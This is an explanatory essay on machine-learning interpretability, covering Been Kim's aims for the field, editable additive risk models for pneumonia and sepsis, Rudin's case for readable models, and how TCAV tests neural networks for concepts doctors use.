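# What interpretability is for: human values, expert knowledge and the standards set for human decision-makers

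## What interpretability is asked to do

Interpretability research tries to make the workings of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their results. *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview with the computer scientist Been Kim, opens with the example of a patient whose doctor tells her she needs surgery. She wants to know why, and she expects an answer she can understand without having gone to medical school. Kim, then at Google Brain and now at Google DeepMind, thinks people should expect at least as much from artificial intelligence.

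A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a patient's test results, into an output, such as a risk score, using a rule learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. A neural network is a model with many layers of small units. Each unit does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes on the result. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the outputs fit the examples, so what the network learns is spread across all those connections. In 2015, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a network, Deep Patient, that identified patients at risk of conditions as different as liver cancer and schizophrenia. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody could tell exactly which features of the data it relied on.

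Such a network is a black box, a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing the model removes the secrecy but not the complexity. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, point out that a complex system may have millions of lines of code and millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so a person can have all of it and still be unable to understand it. Kim recalls that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then directed AI research at Facebook, considered these models "superinterpretable" already, since anyone can look up the value at every node. She replies that people describe a photograph by saying that it shows a dog with puffy hair, not by listing the colour values of pixels 100 to 200.

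*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". A printout of every number in a network does not meet this standard, because a person could not understand the network from it. Interpretability is then the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. The word also refers to the research that tries to increase this understanding.

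Researchers do this in two ways. They can build a model simple enough to read, so that the model is its own explanation. Or they can leave the model as it is and use a separate method to explain its outputs, which gives a post hoc explanation. Kim works mostly on post hoc methods because companies already have models in service and will not replace them just because a researcher offers a more readable one. But a post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, even if it is convincing. A faithful explanation identifies what actually produced the decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a system in which one model chooses the moves in a game and another puts the strategy into words. The second model learned from explanations by human players, so its sentences resemble what a player would say, whether or not they describe how the first model chose.

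### Values, knowledge and everyone

In *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, the slides for a 2018 conference talk, Kim described the purpose of interpretability research as ensuring that "our values are aligned" and "our knowledge is reflected", both of which she considered necessary for using machine learning responsibly. Her example for values was geographical bias in two widely used image-recognition networks. For knowledge, she took diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and compared what a network relied on with what doctors look for. Both examples used TCAV, a technique for measuring how much a concept that people can name, such as stripes, matters to a network's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues had introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017).

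Three years later, Kim (2021), in *Interpretability*, a set of summer-school slides, asks for tools with which "our values are respected" and "human knowledge is reflected when appropriate", and adds the word "everyone". The change from "aligned" to "respected" seems to matter little. "When appropriate" is an important qualifier, because a model that could only repeat what doctors already believe could never correct them. It also fits Kim's other work. Her page lists a study of AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself the game, in which she and her colleagues extracted strategies that human players did not have and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions they had not seen before. Four players is a small sample, though a demanding one. But if some departures from expert knowledge count as discoveries, somebody has to distinguish them from mistakes, and the statement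 of aims gives no rule for that.

Kim wants explanations to make sense to everyone, however little they know about machine learning, and she thinks most of the field falls short of this. Her abstract for *Interpretability for Everyone*, a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS), describes most recent methods as made by machine-learning experts for machine-learning experts. In an interview for a general audience, *Ask a Techspert* (Lewis Åkerman, 2020), her examples of people who need to understand a model included a coffee shop owner who uses one to decide how many beans to buy.

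People disagree about values, and the phrase "our values" on a slide does not settle whose are meant. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) partly answered this by writing that defining what safety or fairness should mean in a given setting is "a moral decision that must be made by the public and their representatives", in which technologists have no special standing. They also remarked that AI systems are "forcing us to quantify our values" more than other technologies had. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) separates the technical question of how to encode values in a machine from the normative question of what ought to be. Apart from both questions, she thinks that machines have no vocabulary yet for some things people care about, and may represent others in a form people cannot read. On this view, interpretability is a means of communication, and the shared vocabulary has to grow before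 anyone can check whether human and machine values match.

### Knowing enough to use the tool

Kim divides the field into two branches. Interpretability for science is the detailed study of how neural networks behave. Interpretability for responsible AI, where she has done most of her work, has the more modest aim of helping people understand a model well enough to use it safely. She illustrates the difference with the example of a chainsaw. She does not fully understand how one works, but she knows from the manual how to avoid cutting her fingers, so she would rather use it than spend five hours with a handsaw, which is easier to understand.

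The analogy is helpful but slightly overstates how well neural networks are understood. A chainsaw has a manual because its makers know how it fails. Nobody has such a manual for a large neural network, and research for responsible use is largely the attempt to write one. Kim later stressed that the two branches need each other. *Beyond interpretability*, the abstract of her 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that studying machines as scientific objects supplies the principles for the tools. The analogy also assumes that the tool that is easier to understand performs worse. Kim's 2021 slides quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Whether they do depends on the task. Kim and Doshi-Velez report that where outcomes involve a lot of chance, researchers can generally find models that are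 both readable and highly predictive, whereas in image recognition the networks that are hard to read perform much better.

Kim's list of non-goals follows from her chainsaw analogy. According to her slides, interpretability does not aim to make all models interpretable or to understand every detail of any one model. It is also not an argument against building very complex models, and it is not only about fairness or gaining users' trust.

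When the Quanta interviewer asked whether her method was really about creating trust in AI, she said that it was not. Psychologists have shown repeatedly that people are gullible, so it is easy to make them trust a system, and their trust is not evidence that the system deserves it. Her goal is to tell people when a system is unsafe. Suppose doctors notice that a cancer model gives a positive result for many images with a bluish tint, which has nothing to do with cancer. If a test shows that the tint affects the model's results, they have found a fault. The 2021 slides make the general point that helping people to distrust a model often matters more than helping them to trust it. By this standard, an explanation may succeed by leading a doctor to stop using the tool, and it may be useless even if users like it.

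The doctors in the example already suspected the tint, and it is less clear whether the methods can reveal flaws that nobody suspects. Kim and Doshi-Velez claimed in 2021 that post hoc methods let people discover flaws they were not looking for. A study that Kim published a year later with Julius Adebayo and others suggests otherwise. By Kim's summary, existing methods can test for a misleading correlation that people already have in mind, but many of them do not help with one that nobody has thought of.

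### Objectives that nobody can write down in full

Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need explanations even when they can measure a model's accuracy, because they usually want more from the model than its training objective contains. Most of Kim's later statements rest on this argument. To train a model, engineers write down an objective, such as the share of correct predictions, and a computer searches for the settings that score best. But people may also want the system to be safe, or not to discriminate, and they often cannot fully express such goals in a formula, a gap that Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness. Training cannot optimise what the formula leaves out, and a test score cannot measure it. If the system can explain its reasoning, however, a person can compare that reasoning with the goals missing from the formula.

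They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and calculate with it. They cannot do this with incompleteness, and according to Kim's slides, more data or a cleverer algorithm will not remove it. Safety is one example, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Fairness in lending is another, because the lender's notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode and an unforeseen bias may turn up. A clinical system that aims only to lower cholesterol does not account for whether patients will keep taking the drug. Sometimes each aim is clear by itself, as with privacy and accurate prediction, but nobody can specify in advance how much of one to give up for the other. The gap is widest in science, because researchers looking for new knowledge cannot say beforehand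 what it will be.

The same argument implies that many systems need no explanation. Some, like the software that picks advertisements, do too little harm when they go wrong. Others, such as aircraft collision avoidance (Doshi-Velez and Kim's example), have been tested and used for so long that people rightly rely on them, so high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation. Kim's slides mention another case, where an explanation would help people game the system. The need can also shrink once people have formalised a notion of privacy or fairness, because they can then check it directly.

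This is a good argument that a gap exists, but a much weaker one that explanations fill it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations only one of the ways to make the gap's effects visible.

Lipton had explained the demand for interpretability in much the same way a year earlier. He argued that people ask for it when the formal objective leaves out things that matter in practice. A hiring algorithm, for example, should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but only productivity is easy to optimise. But he also concluded that "interpretability" refers to several different things. A scientist may want hints about causes to test by experiment. Someone who deploys a model wants to know whether it will still work when conditions change, and a doctor may want useful information alongside the prediction, such as similar past cases. A defendant whose risk score came from a program wants to know that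 it did not discriminate. A method that helps one of these people may not help the others.

The properties that supposedly make a model transparent are also distinct, and a model can have one without the others. A person might be able to work through the whole calculation, say what each part of it means, or know only that the training procedure reliably arrives at a single solution. Lipton argues that a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, can be less transparent than a compact neural network if it has enough inputs, despite the reputation of linear models for being readable. He therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which kind of interpretability they mean.

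The field has been slow to take this up. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) reports that people often think interpretability work lacks practical impact. The first step on its checklist is to define a clear goal and identify the audience, which is close to what Lipton wanted ten years earlier. In 2019 Kim thought that people might abandon AI altogether if interpretability failed, as they had abandoned the expert systems of the 1980s, but so far they have not.

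### What experts know and what patients want

Kim's two aims correspond to two ways a model can go wrong. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) use the example of several drugs that treat depression, and ask which side effects a patient is willing to risk. One drug might tend to disturb sleep and another to cause weight gain. How often each does so is domain knowledge, the kind of thing experts in a field know. Trials can settle it, and a patient who rejects the figures is probably mistaken. Whether bad sleep is worse than extra weight is a value judgement, a decision about what matters, and even a psychiatrist who has read every trial cannot settle it for the patient.

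A model that recommends one of the drugs has built-in answers to both questions, even if nobody considered the second. Whoever chose to score the model only on symptom relief decided, in effect, that side effects don't matter. Different people are also needed to find the two kinds of error. A doctor's training qualifies her to object to a model that treats asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, as one well-known model did, but it doesn't give her similar authority over how much sleep a patient should be willing to lose.

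A patient facing surgery needs both kinds of answer. Even if the operation has an excellent record, she may want a reason for it, because the success rate does not account for what she cares about. Patients presumably expect a doctor to give reasons they can weigh and dispute, rather than an account of what went on in the doctor's brain. Whether that should be enough from a machine is disputed. A doctor may not be able to tell her much more even if she asks. Lipton notes that human beings have none of the forms of transparency he describes, and that people may decide by one process and explain by another. Kim found that medical experts tend to arrive with a list of concepts they want to test a model for, but it is less clear how much of their knowledge the list covers.

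## Editing a risk model to match medical knowledge and values

A doctor who disagrees with what a neural network has learned about asthma cannot simply correct it, because no single part of the network holds that lesson. In a generalized additive model (GAM) she can find it and change it. A GAM gives each input a curve of its own and adds up the scores:

$$g(y) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j)$$

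The inputs $x_1$ to $x_k$ might include a patient's age and temperature. Each input $x_j$ has a curve $f_j$ that turns its value into a score, and $\sum$ means the model adds up these scores. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the score everyone starts with. On the left, $y$ is the prediction and $g$ is a function that puts it on a scale suited to adding scores.

When the prediction is a risk, that scale is log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a risk of 10% has log-odds of about -2.2. Log-odds can be any number, so any total score $s$ can be converted to a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

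A hypothetical hospital admits pneumonia patients if their predicted risk of dying is at least 15%. Its model has an intercept of -2.0, adds 0.4 for one patient's age and subtracts 0.3 for her asthma. Her total is -1.9, which corresponds to a risk of 13.0%, so the hospital sends her home. If someone deletes the asthma term without retraining the model or changing how it treats age, her total rises to -1.6 and her risk to 16.8%, so the hospital admits her.

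### What the pneumonia model learned

The asthma term in this example comes from a real case, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a GAM whose curves are all straight lines. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

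The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule was medically backwards but matched the records. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment seems to have made them less likely to die than other patients.

Testing for accuracy could not have exposed the danger. Researchers normally test a model on past cases that they kept out of its training. Here those cases came from the same hospitals, where asthmatic patients had received the same intensive care and had also tended to survive. A model that rated them low-risk was right about them, and removing the asthma term would probably have lowered its test score. The prediction would go wrong only if a hospital acted on it and sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept them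 alive. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana concludes that whether a model is correct depends on how it is used. The unedited pneumonia model suits a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment.

The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks, but they decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing one weight.

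Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM on the records of 14,199 of the project's patients. It learned the asthma pattern again, and its curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the project's researchers had not noticed. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says the 1990s network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Kim's study with Adebayo had cast doubt on whether post hoc methods can reveal such unsuspected flaws. Here researchers found two by looking at the GAM's curves, although they knew from the asthma case what to look for.

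Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, reanalysed the pneumonia records and found these patterns with every type of model they used. A history of chest pain lowered the odds of dying by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. They also show why an expert should hesitate before changing a strange curve. In intensive-care records, the risk of death was highest among patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and lower among those with the worst readings, who more often received continuous dialysis. An expert who knows that failing kidneys are dangerous could edit the curve so that risk rises with creatinine, and so remove the hint that patients with milder kidney trouble might benefit from the same treatment.

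### A tool for redrawing the curves

Caruana and colleagues pointed out that experts could edit a GAM, but doing so still meant writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors and data scientists make these edits with a mouse. It shows one curve at a time. The user can select a stretch of the curve and drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it with the score at either end, or set it to zero, which deletes its effect. Another tool makes the selected stretch rise (or fall) throughout while changing it as little as possible.

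Because an edit can do harm, the program recalculates the model's accuracy after each one. Users can view accuracy for all patients, for those whose scores the edit affects, or for a group such as women. A second panel shows how the affected patients differ from the rest, and a third lists every edit with its time and a note of the reason. Users can undo any edit and must review them all before saving. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users can still introduce a bias or manipulate the predictions on purpose.

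They tried the program on two models with doctors from their own team. One was the 2015 pneumonia model. The other used the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital to predict which of them should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its training data recorded whether each child had been treated, not whether the child had needed treatment, so before any editing the model reflected what doctors had done.

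### Which edits correct a fact

Some of the edits to the sepsis model corrected clear errors. Its risk curve peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F, although there is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the doctor replaced the peak with a straight line. Predicted risk also fell among children who were breathing extremely slowly, which made no medical sense, so he flattened that part of the curve. Among children breathing faster than normal, the score dipped in places where it should only have risen. A straight line would have removed the dips, but also a plateau that the doctor recognised, because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe moderately fast without needing treatment for sepsis. He therefore chose the tool that made the smallest change and kept the plateau. Another doctor might have drawn these curves a little differently, but would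 also have justified them by physiology.

The edit to the blood pressure curve depended instead on a value judgment. The doctor raised the risk score for all very low readings, even though they were rare and the lowest were most likely measurement errors. At the other end of the curve, he left alone a sudden rise in risk that also came from probable errors. In both places he accepted more false alarms because he thought missing a case of sepsis was worse. Wang and colleagues note that false positives are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so they might edit a similar curve in the opposite direction there.

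Most of the important edits involved both medical knowledge and values. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk dropped sharply after the age of 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. Caruana and colleagues had suspected that the drop was an accident of having so few patients that old, though they acknowledged that people who live so long may be unusually robust. Because nobody knew which explanation was right, the team relied on a value judgement. The doctors were afraid of denying care to old people who needed it, so the team gave patients over 100 the same score as slightly younger ones.

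This edit lowered the model's accuracy by 0.0004, which equals two patients in the team's sample of 5,000. The edit affected only 28 people in that sample, and it made the model wrong about two of them, both survivors whom it now classed as likely to die. The overall drop is tiny because few people live past 100, so it is a poor measure of how the edit affects those who do. The 28 were disproportionately women, who live longer on average. More of the 28 would now go to hospital, and Caruana and colleagues remark that hospitals are dangerous places and that low-risk patients are safer being treated outside them.

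The team handled two other patterns in the pneumonia model in the same cautious way. The predicted risk of dying jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, and they replaced the jump with a gradual rise starting at 81 so that patients just under 87 would not miss care. The 2015 paper had suggested that doctors might treat people over 85 differently, in which case the jump could have been real. The team also deleted the effect of asthma, which gave asthmatic patients an average risk, although untreated asthma probably makes pneumonia more dangerous. The records could not show by how much, because few of these patients had gone without intensive care.

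The sepsis model also had small dips in predicted risk at high fevers, which the doctor removed. He imagined having to explain that a child had died because his temperature fell into one of them. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," he said. He may well be right, but the study did not test this. Wang and colleagues regard accuracy on past data as secondary and say that an edited model must be shown to work in its intended use. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance there. They do not appear to have published any results, and evidence that an edited GAM has improved anyone's treatment is hard to find.

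### Who gets to choose the curve

Disagreements over values may never surface among doctors on one team, but they did when Wang and colleagues gave the program to seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance. These disagreements are more interesting than the participants' enthusiasm for the tool, which is not very informative because they already used GAMs and had answered an advertisement on the message board of a GAM software library.

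The model in this study predicted whether people would repay a loan. The score for repayment was lower among applicants with almost no debt than among those with a little more, and one suggested task was to raise it. Five participants said the pattern made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway. One wanted the curve to go in a single direction and thought other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, would account for inexperience. The other said a model should not "punish people with no debt". A third left the pattern in place, and a fourth was uncomfortable about changing it without asking finance experts.

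So people who agreed about the facts still made different models. The argument about other inputs is also weaker than it looks, because GAM Changer alters only one curve at a time. The curve for open accounts does not change to make up for the edit to the debt curve.

The participant who had made this argument also worried that, with the tool, "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want" instead of letting the model learn it from data. He thought the tool was good as long as users could justify their changes. Another participant considered it more "objective" to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern.

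I doubt that choosing among models is more objective than editing one. Someone who trains several models and keeps the one whose curves look right has also imposed a view, and nobody can see afterwards which curves they rejected. Data scientists were making such choices long before GAM Changer. One participant trained models with different settings and chose among them partly by whether they showed the expected trends. At another participant's company, a legal compliance team decided which inputs to keep. Lenders have a particular motive for such changes, because they must give refused applicants reasons, and those reasons will seem strange if the curve behind them is strange. An auditor can at least question the changes recorded in an editing history, but the record doesn't settle whose values should have prevailed, and the applicants with no debt had no say.

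### Imposing a rule during training

Engineers can also rule out an unwanted shape before training starts. A monotonicity constraint requires that a score never falls as an input rises ($f(a) \le f(b)$ whenever $a < b$), or that it never rises. Training then finds the best-fitting curve among those that obey the constraint. If the score may never fall, the curve stays flat where the data would otherwise make it fall.

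The mathematics is the same whether a rule expresses a fact, such as "Sepsis risk does not fall as a fever gets worse," or a value, such as "Nobody gets a worse score for owing less." A lender can impose the second rule even if people without debt really do repay less often, because it is a decision about how to treat borrowers. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) presents such constraints as a form of deontological ethics, in which some things are wrong whatever their consequences. The comparison fits because the rule holds for every applicant, however much accuracy the model loses.

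Caruana and colleagues warn that when researchers add or remove an input and retrain, the curves for related inputs change. Constraining one curve during training can have the same effect. If a lender forbids any penalty for low debt, training may shift some of that penalty to people with few open accounts, who often have low debt too. Editing after training avoids this, but the curves then don't fit together quite as well. Neither method can supply missing knowledge. If engineers required that asthma never lower the risk in the pneumonia model, training would set its effect to zero, which is the same result as deleting it.

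Some recent work combines the two approaches. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) uses a type of GAM built from small decision trees to predict lateral spreading, a sideways movement of the ground. Its method finds the part of a curve that contradicts physical knowledge, fits a new curve to the trustworthy part under a constraint such as monotonicity, and replaces the old curve with the new one. GAMs often include a few terms for pairs of inputs, and the method repairs those too, since an error removed from a single curve can remain in a pair term. It corrects only inputs that have a clear physical meaning and a strong influence on the predictions. The slope of the ground has a clear meaning but little influence in that model, so the method leaves its curves unchanged.

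### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that readable models often predict as well as complex ones, so a hospital that wants an editable model may not have to accept more mistakes. She finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the inputs are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

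Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 pieces of information and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. The length of the questionnaire also causes errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of questionnaires contain a mistake.

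Rudin also gives a general reason to expect readable models to exist. When data is limited, many different models are usually almost equally accurate. She calls this collection the Rashomon set, and if it is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. This is a reason to look for such a model but doesn't prove that one exists, and she concedes that finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time.

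Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile because the alternative, a black box with a post hoc explanation, has a flaw that better methods cannot remove. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would itself be a readable model, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is partly wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a defendant cannot tell whether his case is in the other 10%. Even if it always agreed, it could still misdescribe how the model reached its predictions. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, an explanation could reproduce the model's predictions using race when the model never used race. Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well, and she had not yet found a case that required a black box.

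The medical evidence mostly supports her where the inputs are measurements and yes-or-no facts. The 2015 GAM had an AUC of 0.857 on the pneumonia records, slightly better than the black-box methods tested beside it, and Lengerich and colleagues found their GAMs comparable to neural networks. But both papers come from researchers who develop or promote these models. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* describes the same type of GAM as one that sacrifices accuracy for explainability. Sometimes a more complex method does slightly better. In *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, Elizabeth Alpern and colleagues compared logistic regression with a more complex method based on decision trees, and HealthDay reports AUCs of 0.92 and 0.94 respectively on test data from 719,298 emergency visits. It is a value judgement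 whether the extra 0.02 is worth giving up a model that doctors can read and correct.

Rudin's argument is harder to make for images. A GAM of an X-ray would need a curve for the brightness of each pixel, and doctors have no views about individual pixels. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage here, but she denies that they have to be black boxes. She describes a network for identifying birds that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adds up the similarities. The network decides by making these comparisons, so the explanation is not post hoc, and such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. They are less transparent than a GAM, though, because a user can see that the network matched two heads but not necessarily what made them similar. They also have no curves that a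 user could redraw to correct the model.

Rudin says much less about text. One approach since then is to have a language model turn text into factors that people can name, and to base the prediction on those factors. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a language model labels patients' notes with such factors, and clinicians review the factors and the patients for whom the prediction was wrong. Data scientists then turn the clinicians' comments into new instructions for the language model or changes to the code, so the clinicians do not edit the model themselves.

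*IDEA* (2026) gives users more direct control by letting them add or remove factors, or say how much one should count relative to another. They do this in probabilities because log-odds are hard to judge by eye. In the invented example, asthma took 0.3 off the score, which lowered that patient's risk by 3.8 percentage points, but the same 0.3 would lower a risk of 50% by about 7 points. *IDEA* therefore averages a factor's effect on the probability over every combination of the other factors, then adjusts the model to match the expert's request with as few side effects as possible.

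In both systems, the language model that reads the text is still a black box. A doctor can see how much weight a factor such as "recent fall" has, but she has to trust the label or read the note to know whether a particular patient fell. The co-design system shows clinicians the labels for each note, so they can check some of them.

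## Testing a neural network for concepts that doctors use

An eye specialist who checks a photograph of the retina for diabetic retinopathy looks for named signs, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. A neural network receives the same photograph as a grid of numbers, and a common method, the saliency map, explains the network's output in terms of individual pixels. It measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for a diagnosis, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect.

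The map shows the specialist where the network was sensitive, but not what it found there. A bright patch over a blood vessel could mean that the network recognised a microaneurysm, or that it reacted to the colour of the photograph at that spot. Each map also describes only one photograph. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures, one of which has brighter ears on its map. To learn how much ears affect the network's output in general, someone would have to look through many maps and guess. The maps may not depend much on what the network has learned, since Adebayo and others found that networks with random settings produce similar ones.

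### How TCAV works

TCAV, the technique behind Kim's examples of values and knowledge, starts from the doctor's concept instead of the pixels. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether "fused glands", a sign of cancer in cell specimens, matter to a network that classifies images of those specimens. She collects some images that show fused glands (Kim suggests 20) and a set of random images. The software runs all the images through the network and records the activations in one layer, which are the numbers its units produce. If the layer has 500 units, each image becomes a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space.

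A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the fused-gland points from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the fused-gland side. The network does not change, and nobody needs to have labelled fused glands when training it.

The next step is to ask what happens to the cancer score if an image's activations move slightly in that direction. The answer is a directional derivative:

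$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the list of activations that image $x$ produces in layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ is the part of the network that turns those activations into a score for class $k$, in this case cancer. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the score rises as each activation rises, and $v_C^l$ is the CAV for concept $C$, scaled to length 1. The dot means multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adding up the results.

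In a layer with only two units, the gradient for one image might be (0.6, -0.2) and the CAV (0.8, 0.6). The derivative is 0.6 × 0.8 + (-0.2) × 0.6 = 0.36. It is positive, so making the image slightly more like the fused-gland examples, as the network represents them, would raise its cancer score. The software repeats this for every image in the cancer class. If the derivative is positive for 70 out of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.7.

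The score is the share of images for which the derivative is positive, so an image with a derivative of 0.36 counts the same as one with 0.0036. A concept with a tiny positive influence on every image would score 1.0. A score of 0.7 for fused glands means that the derivative was positive for 70% of the images, not that fused glands account for 70% of the diagnosis. In Quanta Magazine, Kim simplifies this by describing the score as how much the probability of a cancer prediction increases when the labelled pictures are added. In the paper, the pictures only define a direction, and the score doesn't measure the size of an increase.

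Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even if the images in the first set have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random images for each run. They keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5, the score they would expect from a direction unrelated to the class. A concept that consistently lowers the class score can also pass. When they tested a widely used image network on zebras, "striped" passed but "dotted" failed, despite a high score in one layer. The same network was also sensitive to the concept "female" when recognising aprons, although nobody had trained it to recognise gender.

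### Checking the scores against a known answer

Explanations of a network are hard to check because usually nobody knows what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues built a case where they could find out. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption at the bottom. For one network the caption always matched the picture, and for the other three they replaced it with a random word at different rates. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To see which each network had used, they tested it on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly.

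All four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs. For cucumbers, they relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores matched both patterns.

The researchers then tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used the networks trained with 0% and 100% random captions. Each person saw maps for only one network and did six tasks, covering the three classes and two ways of making the maps. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their maps, rated on 10-point scales how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were.

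They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The two types of map never both gave people the right impression.

This is good evidence against using saliency maps for this purpose, but weaker evidence for TCAV than it may seem, because the participants never saw any TCAV scores. The study compared the scores themselves with people's interpretations of saliency maps, and people might misread the scores too.

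### Where the eye model and the specialist disagreed

The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most advanced). Doctors associate different signs with different levels. At level 4, the concepts doctors consider relevant had high TCAV scores, and a concept they consider irrelevant had a low one.

At level 1, the mild form, microaneurysms correctly had a high score, but so did a sign the paper labels HMA, which is more common at level 2. The network also often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The specialist who looked at these results said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

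The specialist's objection to the network's use of HMA rests on more than her own opinion, because it fits a mistake that the network was known to make. Reliance on HMA is still only a plausible explanation for the mistake, because the researchers did not reduce it and check whether the grades improved. TCAV offers no way to do that. The doctors who edited the pneumonia model could make changes themselves, but the eye specialist would have had to ask an engineer to retrain the network. She was also the only expert the researchers consulted about the results.

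### When a concept vector misleads

TCAV can test for a concept only if the concept is visible in examples. Kim gives love as an example of a concept that would be hard to test for in an image network. Her list of what doctors consider when diagnosing cancer includes fused glands, but also the patient's age and earlier chemotherapy, which a doctor cannot point to in a picture of cells. She could collect specimens from older patients, but the CAV would then represent whatever those specimens happened to have in common.

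The same thing can happen with concepts that seem easy to show. Kim and colleagues made a CAV from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because the executives wore pinstriped suits. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Ramaswamy and others which found that different sets of examples for the same concepts can lead to inconsistent conclusions about a network. Repeating the test with new random images does not protect against this, because the examples of the concept stay the same. Two hospitals that used different examples of the same sign could test one network and disagree about whether the sign matters to its predictions.

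Concepts can also be entangled. If two signs usually occur together, their CAVs will point in similar directions, and a high score for one may be due to the other. Kim and colleagues noticed this with brown hair and black hair, and suggested training the classifier to separate the two concepts directly. That helps only if the user knows which concepts may be entangled. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) recommends checking whether related concepts depend on each other as expected, and making CAVs in several layers, because different layers can represent different aspects of a concept. It applies this advice to an earlier study of skin cancer diagnosis that had used a single layer. It also suggests checking whether a CAV depends on the position of things in the image, as it should for dark corners but not for the presence of a ruler.

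### Building the concepts into the model

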